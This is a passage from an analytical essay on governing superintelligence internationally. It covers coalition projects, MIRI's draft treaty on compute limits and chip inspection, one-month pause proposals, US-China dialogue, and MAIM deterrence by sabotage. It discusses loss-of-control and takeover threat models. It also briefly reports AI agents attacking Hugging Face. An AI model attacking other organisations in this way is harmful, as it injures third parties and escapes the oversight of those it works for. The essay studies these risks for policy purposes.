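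The authors think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could step in and take control. A single government's project is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or cut off its chipmaking supplies. A coalition is the hardest to stop, because it has more power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. The coalition they recommend is therefore more likely to become a world government. They accept this because they think a coalition is less likely to turn into a dictatorship, which they consider the main danger.

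### Democracies or the whole world

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by all countries, mainly because they think it is more feasible. The United States would have to give up far more power in a global project, and pushing for one might lead it to build AGI alone.

They also argue that including everyone would add little. Moving from one ruler to 100 million people increases the number with a say by eight factors of ten, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Neither arrangement represents future generations, animals or digital minds, which they expect to greatly outnumber living people.

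By the same arithmetic, including allies adds little representation. The United States has about 340 million people, and the other eight founders bring the total to about 760 million, little more than double. Opening the project to the whole world would multiply that total by about eleven. The case for including allies therefore has to rest on their ability to stop an American autocracy rather than on representation. A head count also misses that the excluded 90 per cent are on average much poorer than the founders' citizens and may want very different things from AGI.

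The paper also raises the concern that global democracy could produce less democratic results. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. But people who want a strong leader at home would not necessarily accept a foreign one with superintelligence.

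MacAskill offers a better argument for a coalition in his note on the project's design. He says that each member would demand checks on the others, and that the median leader of a democracy is much less likely to want to be a dictator than a leader picked at random. But the voting rules weaken this case, because the American president, with 52 per cent of the vote, would matter far more than the median leader, and the others could restrain him only on major decisions.

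The founders would also write the rules for everyone else, which MacAskill himself calls unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. Forethought rejects one country, one vote partly because people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times an American's voting power. Intelsat for AGI would create a similar imbalance in America's favour. About 340 million Americans would hold 52 per cent, while more than 7 billion people outside the founding countries would share 10 per cent unless their governments bought more. Even if that 10 per cent carried votes, an American would have over 100 times the voting power of someone outside the founding countries. MacAskill defends the imbalance as necessary to get America to take part.

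If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Fixed voting weights avoid this, but they could become badly out of proportion over time, and the proposal's only remedy is renegotiation.

### Provoking the countries outside

MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the prospect of a world government could lead outsiders to steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. They therefore propose giving outsiders large benefits and "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty, but giving authoritarian governments little formal power.

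The benefits might persuade a small country that had no chance of building AGI itself. They would be less likely to persuade China, which has its own AI industry and nuclear weapons to protect. China also could not enforce the reassurances once the project had a decisive advantage, and Aschenbrenner's offer has the same problem. The coalition might even frighten China more, because the allies would bring their chip industries.

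Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace proposals for an international monopoly back to the Baruch Plan and the American report it was based on. They say that such proposals face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy, and they warn that even an unjustified fear of a rival's first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. The Baruch Plan at least offered the Soviet Union a seat in the agency, whereas Intelsat for AGI would only let China buy shares, and never enough to give it a veto by itself.

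Rendall and colleagues expect enforcement to get harder over time, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, where a limit on compute would not catch them. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology of a project with many member states from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. MacAskill agrees that more participants could make security harder. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even where the larger schemes fail, since it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

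### Forethought's doubts

Forethought published most of the series as work in progress and did not plan to continue the research. Its January 2026 notes also include a proposed convention to govern an intelligence explosion, which would not need a joint project. MacAskill tentatively called the international project feasible and desirable, and thought it worth having a good design ready in case some event suddenly changed the political mood. His main worries were that the arrangement would be novel, that a slow bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and that the project might concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. An interview summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, and not necessarily as the ideal path.

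He had also become more hesitant since first writing the note, for two reasons given in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version. He now thought it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted, and more likely that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If the explosion is muted, the first project probably won't become a world government, so its constitution matters less. If customer demand is enough to make AI reliable, there is less need for a monopoly to allow more time for safety work.

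Later evidence on both reasons is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for present AI supports the first, but Chan and colleagues' estimates for fully automated research count against it. On alignment, the Hugging Face attack six months after he published the note shows that commercial incentives had not yet produced reliable AI at a leading company. Those incentives may still do so, since few customers want agents that attack other firms.

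## Treaties that stop or slow development

MacAskill's international project would build AGI and limit who else may build it. A treaty could instead forbid every government and company, including those that negotiated it, from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

By 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted nobody to build superintelligence. That year he and Nate Soares argued in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. In November MIRI's technical governance team published the text of a possible agreement to prevent this, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is far more detailed than *An international treaty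 to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which already contained a draft moratorium with provisions borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the 2025 text as only one example of such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, which might last decades.

### The MIRI draft

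The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agreed. Other countries would join the agreement but would not sit on the Council at first. A technical body would count chips, inspect data centres and propose changes to the rules, and either government could veto its actions. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it expected the West to outvote it, but China could not be outvoted under this agreement. Countries outside the Council would have much less say, because amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them.

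Members would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the MAGIC proposal. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. For new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and could use only training methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is stricter than existing rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out models at around 10²⁶ FLOP for closer scrutiny, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress aims at something comparable.

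To enforce the limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones.

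Limits on computing power would not be enough alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years would match a run of 10²⁷ today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training across many small sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

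Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, a member could impose sanctions, then sabotage or seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence afterwards. These terms are much harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left before testing a bomb in 2006.

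### A singleton for one purpose

The Council would not fully meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because it could not set taxes or borders and most countries would govern themselves on matters other than superintelligence. But Bostrom allowed for a singleton without a ruler, in which everyone follows the same rules and can punish those who break them. On one interpretation of the draft, the ban would be the highest authority on superintelligence if no state, signatory or not, could break it. That authority might also last, because it would ban the technology most likely to let a state overthrow it.

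The draft comes closest to creating a single authority over smaller countries. Its control over the United States and China would be much weaker, and the arrangement between them would be more like a truce. An inspector could visit a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice only if the whole Council approved, so either country could refuse a visit to its own territory. The Council also could not find either country in breach without that country's consent. To check and enforce the other's compliance, each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, on whistleblowers, and on its right under the agreement to attack the other's data centres.

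Scher and colleagues hold a strong form of the need premise because they think one government or company acting alone could endanger everyone. They also take the takeoff premise seriously, warning that once AI does AI research, it could become far more capable than people within months or a few years. But they don't think anyone should win the race. They accept that an obedient superintelligence might give its owner unrivalled power, but they don't think developers will learn to make one obey in time. So they accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement, a lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei most want to protect.

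### Finding hidden chips

A government might sign the agreement but hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table combines these judgements with their assumption that an H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice.

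| Hidden H100s | Would others find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government could therefore probably break the limit in secret in less than two weeks. To train a model a hundred times larger in a reasonable time, it would need a data centre that others would probably find. The low limit provides a safety margin, but only while the research ban holds. If algorithms kept improving at the past rate, this hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years.

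Recent experience with tracking chips is discouraging. At 2025 prices, the $2.5 billion of servers allegedly smuggled in the Supermicro case is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Smuggling might be harder under a treaty because the Chinese government would help look for the chips, though it could quietly stop looking if it wanted to cheat.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips in declared data centres are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They could also replace the fast cables between chips with slower ones, because training requires much faster links than running a finished model. The best solution would be chips that securely report their own use, but a 2024 estimate put such chips two to five years away, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until then, inspectors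 would have to stay on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

Events in 2026 have made the task harder. The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's own figures, AI was doing part of the company's research with little supervision. If models can do this work, inspectors would also have to check what people ask existing models to do, and the team doubts that anyone knows how to do that reliably. Openly available models such as Kimi K3 make this harder still, because no treaty can recall them.

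### Cheating and breakout

Whether a government would cheat in secret depends partly on what it thinks it could gain. In the invented numbers used earlier for the Manhattan Trap, joint restraint is worth 4 and a race is worth 1. Suppose that building superintelligence alone is worth *W*, and that a government caught cheating ends up in a race. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *p*, which is better than restraint only when *p* is below (*W* − 4)/(*W* − 1). A 25 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating when *W* is 5, but the chance must be about 67 per cent when *W* is 10. If *W* is below 4, perhaps because the government expects to lose control of what it builds, it has no reason to cheat.

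So the agreement would need the least policing if the governments signing it already shared MIRI's fears. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government shared them. If leaders instead believed Aschenbrenner, who thinks the winner could disarm any rival, *W* would be very large, and even good inspectors might not deter them from cheating.

A government could also attempt breakout, openly breaking the agreement and trying to finish before anyone could stop it. The draft makes this easier by leaving the chips in place so that people can keep using the AI they have. If a country expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, or sooner if it used several data centres. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence. If governments destroyed the chips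 and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of present AI. The team preferred to keep the chips because it is optimistic that other countries would intervene quickly enough. Intervening could mean attacking a nuclear power within weeks, since the country breaking the agreement might be the United States or China.

### Whether the inspectors could become oppressive

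Bostrom feared that global governance might create a single point of failure, and the MIRI agreement would give officials the power to question AI researchers, follow their careers and forbid some of their work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

The best reply is that the mandate can be narrow. The technical body would deal only with large clusters and research that leads towards superintelligence, and could exempt uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities without governing the countries that host them. The technical body would also have no superintelligence of its own, so a corrupt director would control inspectors and records but not an unbeatable weapon. In this respect it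 would be safer than a consortium like MAGIC, which would both enforce a ban and build the technology.

The mandate may be hard to keep narrow. If researchers found much more efficient algorithms despite the ban, the limits would have to fall, and eventually ordinary home computers might be powerful enough to matter. The team says that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The director could also tighten some limits immediately for 30 days, after which either government could end the change. These vetoes would protect people against a rule that one of the two governments disliked, but not against one that both found convenient, such as a definition of forbidden research wide enough to cover their critics.

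Scher and colleagues also argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong against an unregulated race, but less persuasive to anyone who thinks ordinary regulation could keep several companies in check. The agreement also would not settle who should eventually hold this power. The team suggests that governments might lift the ban once they had, among other things, a globally monitored project to develop AI. They would then have to decide who ran it, which would bring back the trust premise.

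### A one-month pause

In another note from Forethought's series, MacAskill (2026) makes a proposal that would require much less of governments. The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI work for one month when an intelligence explosion seems about to begin. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when that point had come. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on topics such as further AI development, new weapons, space resources and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused verifiably and did not try to steal American models.

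MacAskill chose this moment because better AI could help the negotiators, and politicians would find the danger easier to see. The month-long pause would also use up little of the American lead, which is several times as long. At the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' example, software improves by only about 17 per cent in a month. By then, however, a month might not be enough to negotiate an agreement. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the main powers had brought a draft. MacAskill suggests that governments could extend the pause, but that would use up more of the lead.

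The greater weakness is enforcement, which Forethought says might not work. MacAskill expects that the United States would have the final say on most questions. If the intelligence explosion then went as he fears, the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. He hopes that it would keep its word anyway, or that the delegates would agree to continue AI development as an international project. The convention would not create a singleton, but it might be the last chance for other countries to influence the terms of one. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would stop AI development while other countries still had the power to object.

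### What governments have agreed to by December 2026

Several public appeals came before any official step. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. Such appeals may influence politicians but have no legal force. In July 2026 the United Nations also invited all 193 member states to the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes.

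American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both sides to talk about losing control of AI but warned against expecting a treaty. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

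On the eve of the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. It is unclear whether officials held a formal session by the end of November.

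Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

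None of this limits what either country may build. At most, each government has promised to warn the other of serious incidents and to keep talking. Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route to the agreement they propose. The second stage includes a secure channel between officials, advance notice of large training runs, and confidential yearly reports on the most dangerous systems. The two governments have announced neither the notice nor the reports. Limits on training come only in the third and fourth stages.

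The United States and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but took nine more years to agree on the first limits on long-range missiles. The United States and China would have less time than that if Amodei is right about the danger from swarms of AI agents.

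## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Under the MIRI draft, governments would agree to a ban and could then attack the data centres of a state that broke it. In March 2025, three Americans argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that the threat of sabotage would restrain governments even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. They called the standoff they expected Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

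Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. Another is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, much as governments guard the material for nuclear weapons. Under the third, competitiveness, the United States would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and make more advanced chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

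Hendrycks and his co-authors call their whole plan the "Multipolar Strategy" and contrast it with a "Monopoly Strategy", in which one country races to superintelligence to control everyone else. They object that a monopoly strategy assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone dying, without trying to stop the project. Aschenbrenner's plan is the closest to a monopoly strategy of those described so far.

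### Why a rival would not wait

The argument for deterrence by threat of sabotage is that a rival close to superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not it could control its AI. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it could overwhelm every other state, as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A government therefore has a reason to disable the rival's project without first settling whether people can control superintelligence. Tegmark's case against the entente, by contrast, depends on loss of control being likely.

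Each government should know that the others reason this way, so none should expect a bid for sole control to succeed. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter them from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these threats orderly by agreeing on a ladder of escalation. A government would begin with spying and covert interference, move to open disruption if the rival continued, and only then use physical force against AI facilities. The last step would be hostilities that threaten more than the rival's AI. Each step would show resolve and give the rival a chance to back down. States would also build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

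Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't discuss the singleton argument premise by premise, so this comparison is an interpretation. They accept the takeoff premise and base it on an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without any people. They also accept a strong form of the conversion premise. They reject the path premise because they expect other states to stop anyone who tries to reach a unipolar position. They reject the trust premise as well. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

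Their rejection of the path premise depends on the two premises they accept. If a lead in AI made a country only somewhat richer and stronger, no rival would risk a war over it, as the discussion of "The Manhattan Trap" showed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that superintelligence would lead to world domination, partly because America and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive AI improvement could turn those months into an enormous gap.

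Experts also disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats this as a serious danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may make deception easier, which would help each side hide its weapons.

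MAIM depends on governments believing that superintelligence might be decisive, whether or not it would be. Delaney puts the chance that China will come to believe this at about 70 per cent. For deterrence to work, China would also have to be willing to act, and Washington would have to back down. If each of these further steps also had a 70 per cent chance, given the one before, the chance of all three would be about a third.

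### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy its enemy, because many of its weapons would survive. MAIM differs from this arrangement in almost every way.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can see | Missile launches and test explosions | Large data centres, but not easily what researchers are doing in them |
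| What crosses the line | A nuclear attack | No single event; the authors' main example is fully automated AI research |
| Time to respond | Under half an hour for a long-range missile | Perhaps months, if the recursion is slow |
| What the threat does | Punishes an attack after it happens | Disables a project before it succeeds |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to sabotage, until the danger is over |

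The time to respond is the only point in the table that clearly favours MAIM. A president who hears that missiles are on the way has minutes to decide, while a government that suspects an intelligence recursion could check its evidence and consult its allies before acting.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by whether it shares MAD's features. MAD depends on retaliation, but MAIM depends on preemption, so MAIM needs neither a force that survives an attack nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons.

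That example is not encouraging. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay by David Abecassis, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The United States later bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and has since fought a war with Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

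In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the standard response to danger. MAD is also most stable when each side protects its weapons, while MAIM is most stable when each side leaves its AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening those projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

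In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles by signing a treaty that limited missile defences, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But they took 23 years after the first Soviet atomic bomb test to reach that agreement, and staying vulnerable is more complicated with AI because the guards and network defences that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that companies protect their models from terrorists, and Aschenbrenner wants them protected from China, but better security also weakens the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

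### Seeing the danger in time

A government has to observe its rival's AI work to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible errors. A government might miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or it might mistake normal work for a threat and attack unnecessarily.

The second error could easily be the more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the rival is bidding for superintelligence. The government's spies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of years with a bid and 20 per cent of years without one. In any year, the chance of a true alarm is then 4 per cent and the chance of a false one is 19 per cent, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. Better spying would improve these odds, but it would need to be more accurate still if real bids were rarer.

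MIRI's essay gives several reasons why spying on AI development is hard. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a company can approach the level of capability that would provoke sabotage without aiming for it. Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can make a model much more capable after its main training. A government could also approach that level in steps too small to justify an attack.

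Anthropic estimated that AI does 26 per cent of the company's research with only high-level supervision. A recursion means fully autonomous research, so Anthropic had not crossed the line. A rival that waited for 100 per cent might be too late, but no lower figure, such as 26 or 60 per cent, is an obvious point at which to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. They note that American generals have said they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and that no state has taken down the American power grid. They add that laws constrain people with words as loose as "reasonable". These examples support their case less than they suggest, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, and courts decide afterwards what was reasonable. No court can settle a disagreement between two governments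 about whether a recursion has started. Hendrycks and Khoja would partly make up for this with constant talks between the two sides.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also favors inspections, and says the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, since a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The argument is not entirely circular, because states can begin with spying, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax. The companies also publish a good deal about their progress. These sources may be enough for a first crude threat, but states would then have their least reliable information during the most dangerous period, before inspections begin.

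If the recursion were very fast, even good information could come too late. Abecassis notes that some people think it plausible that a recursion would be too fast to detect and answer, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. The 17 months of acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example would be long enough for a rival to respond if it noticed early. But companies keep their best models internal for months, so the rival might not learn of the acceleration until much of that time had passed.

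Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Satellites and spies can detect these activities more easily than a research method, but this line would also stop much useful AI. The draft treaty published seven months later takes this approach.

### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Developers save copies of their models during training, so a company can usually restart from the last good copy. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players play the American and Chinese governments, and the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but he had not yet seen it stop either one. He admits the sample is small.

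Delay might still be enough to prevent a monopoly. Suppose the leader is 24 months from superintelligence and its rival is seven months behind. If the rival's sabotage cuts the leader's speed by 23 per cent, they finish together. If the leader is only six months away, the cut has to be 54 per cent. A rival that starts early therefore needs to do much less damage, though that is also when it has the least evidence of danger. The leader would probably retaliate. If each side slowed the other by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead and its lead in months would grow.

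Delay also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM. If two governments reached superintelligence at the same time, neither would have sole control of it, but either could still lose control of its AI.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a government even if the sabotage would work. A government loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so an ambitious government might as well try.

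Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop such a government. Sabotage directed at recursion would push the government towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning, the other states would know its intentions and could consider what to do next.

These effects would slow a race, but the last one changes the kind of threat. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes an action fail, from punishment, which leaves a state worse off for taking the action even if it succeeds. MAIM begins as a threat of denial. If sabotage only delays the project, or if losing the project to sabotage is no worse than giving it up, the threat has to include punishment to deter. Abecassis thinks this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

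### Whether the threats would cause a war

Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself, since spies would make mistakes and breakthroughs would surprise people with or without a doctrine. In their view, a government that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and threatening to sabotage its project is self-defence. They also think that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of stopping or copying the leader by other means, and that a series of gradually escalating steps gives these states an alternative.

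The dispute is partly about what governments would do if nobody had proposed MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt them, so the capability will exist anyway. Mazarr sees no sign that officials in either country yet expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, announcing the doctrine could lead them to expect one. But his evidence covers only the present, and officials could change their minds quickly if AI research accelerated.

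Accidents may be a greater danger than either side acknowledges. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese AI company, Beijing could mistake the attack for the start of an American campaign and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can prove who carried out an act of sabotage. Sabotage can work without such proof, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it may punish the wrong country. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help if each government believed the other's reports.

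### How a threat changes the race

RAND has published a mathematical model in which each government weighs the benefits of being first against the risks when deciding whether to speed up AGI development. According to RAND's newsletter, the race could be a prisoner's dilemma.

Sabotage can change that. The table uses the invented values from the discussion of the Manhattan Trap, in which racing alone is worth 5. It assumes that sabotaging a lone racer works half the time and, when it works, leaves both sides as badly off as a race would.

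| What happens | Value to a government without sabotage | Value with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the threat of sabotage, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With the threat, it does better by matching its rival, whether that means racing or holding back. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, which talks and inspections can help to solve.

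A larger prize or frequent false alarms could undermine this result. If winning alone were worth 10, a lone race would be worth 5.5 even with sabotage, and racing would again be better in every case. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the prize as enormous, which makes deterrence harder. False alarms would also weaken deterrence, because a government gains less from holding back if it may be sabotaged anyway. If that risk were one in three, restraint would be worth only 3, no more than racing alone.

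Mazarr and Mueller, two of the RAND commentary's three authors, have since helped to propose alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI and invest heavily in making society and the AI industry hard to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI resilient enough to discourage an attack. The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country "rides out" a first strike before it responds.

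These plans take nearly the opposite position to MAIM on the physical protection of AI, and the choice between them depends mostly on the takeoff and conversion premises. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. If he is right, well-protected data centres are harmless, and threatening to attack them creates needless danger. But if a recursion could bring a decisive advantage within a year or two, a rival would see strong protection as a sign that it would soon be unable to stop the project, and might attack before the protection was finished. Mazarr's promises of restraint would have to prevent this, but he accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

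### How long a standoff could last

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". In their conclusion, they imagine states eventually proceeding with a slow recursion supervised by several governments. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja said they hoped MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to verifiable deterrence. They expect spying and threats to lead to inspections, and inspections to make agreements enforceable.

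Technical progress would probably end the standoff even if governments wanted it to be permanent. MAIM depends on dangerous projects being large enough to find. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, work that now takes 100,000 H100 chips about four months would, in a little over six years, take 100 chips the same time, and a cluster that small would be hard to find. Unlike the draft treaty, MAIM does not ban research into more efficient training, and the competitiveness part of the strategy encourages governments to keep improving their AI.

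A stable MAIM would therefore be multipolar for a time, but what followed might not be. Someone would have to decide how fast the supervised recursion went and what the resulting AI was told to do. If one body made those decisions and no state could overrule it, that body would be at least the beginnings of a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though Hendrycks and his co-authors do not describe it that way. If each government kept the ability to sabotage the joint work, power would remain divided among them, but there would still be a risk that one of them would carry out the sabotage.

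Even during the standoff, only a few states would share power. Russia could have a say without leading in AI, as long as it could do enough damage to the states that did. A country that could neither build superintelligence nor threaten a project elsewhere would have no say in what limits the others set or when they lifted them.

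## Proposals to keep power spread among many

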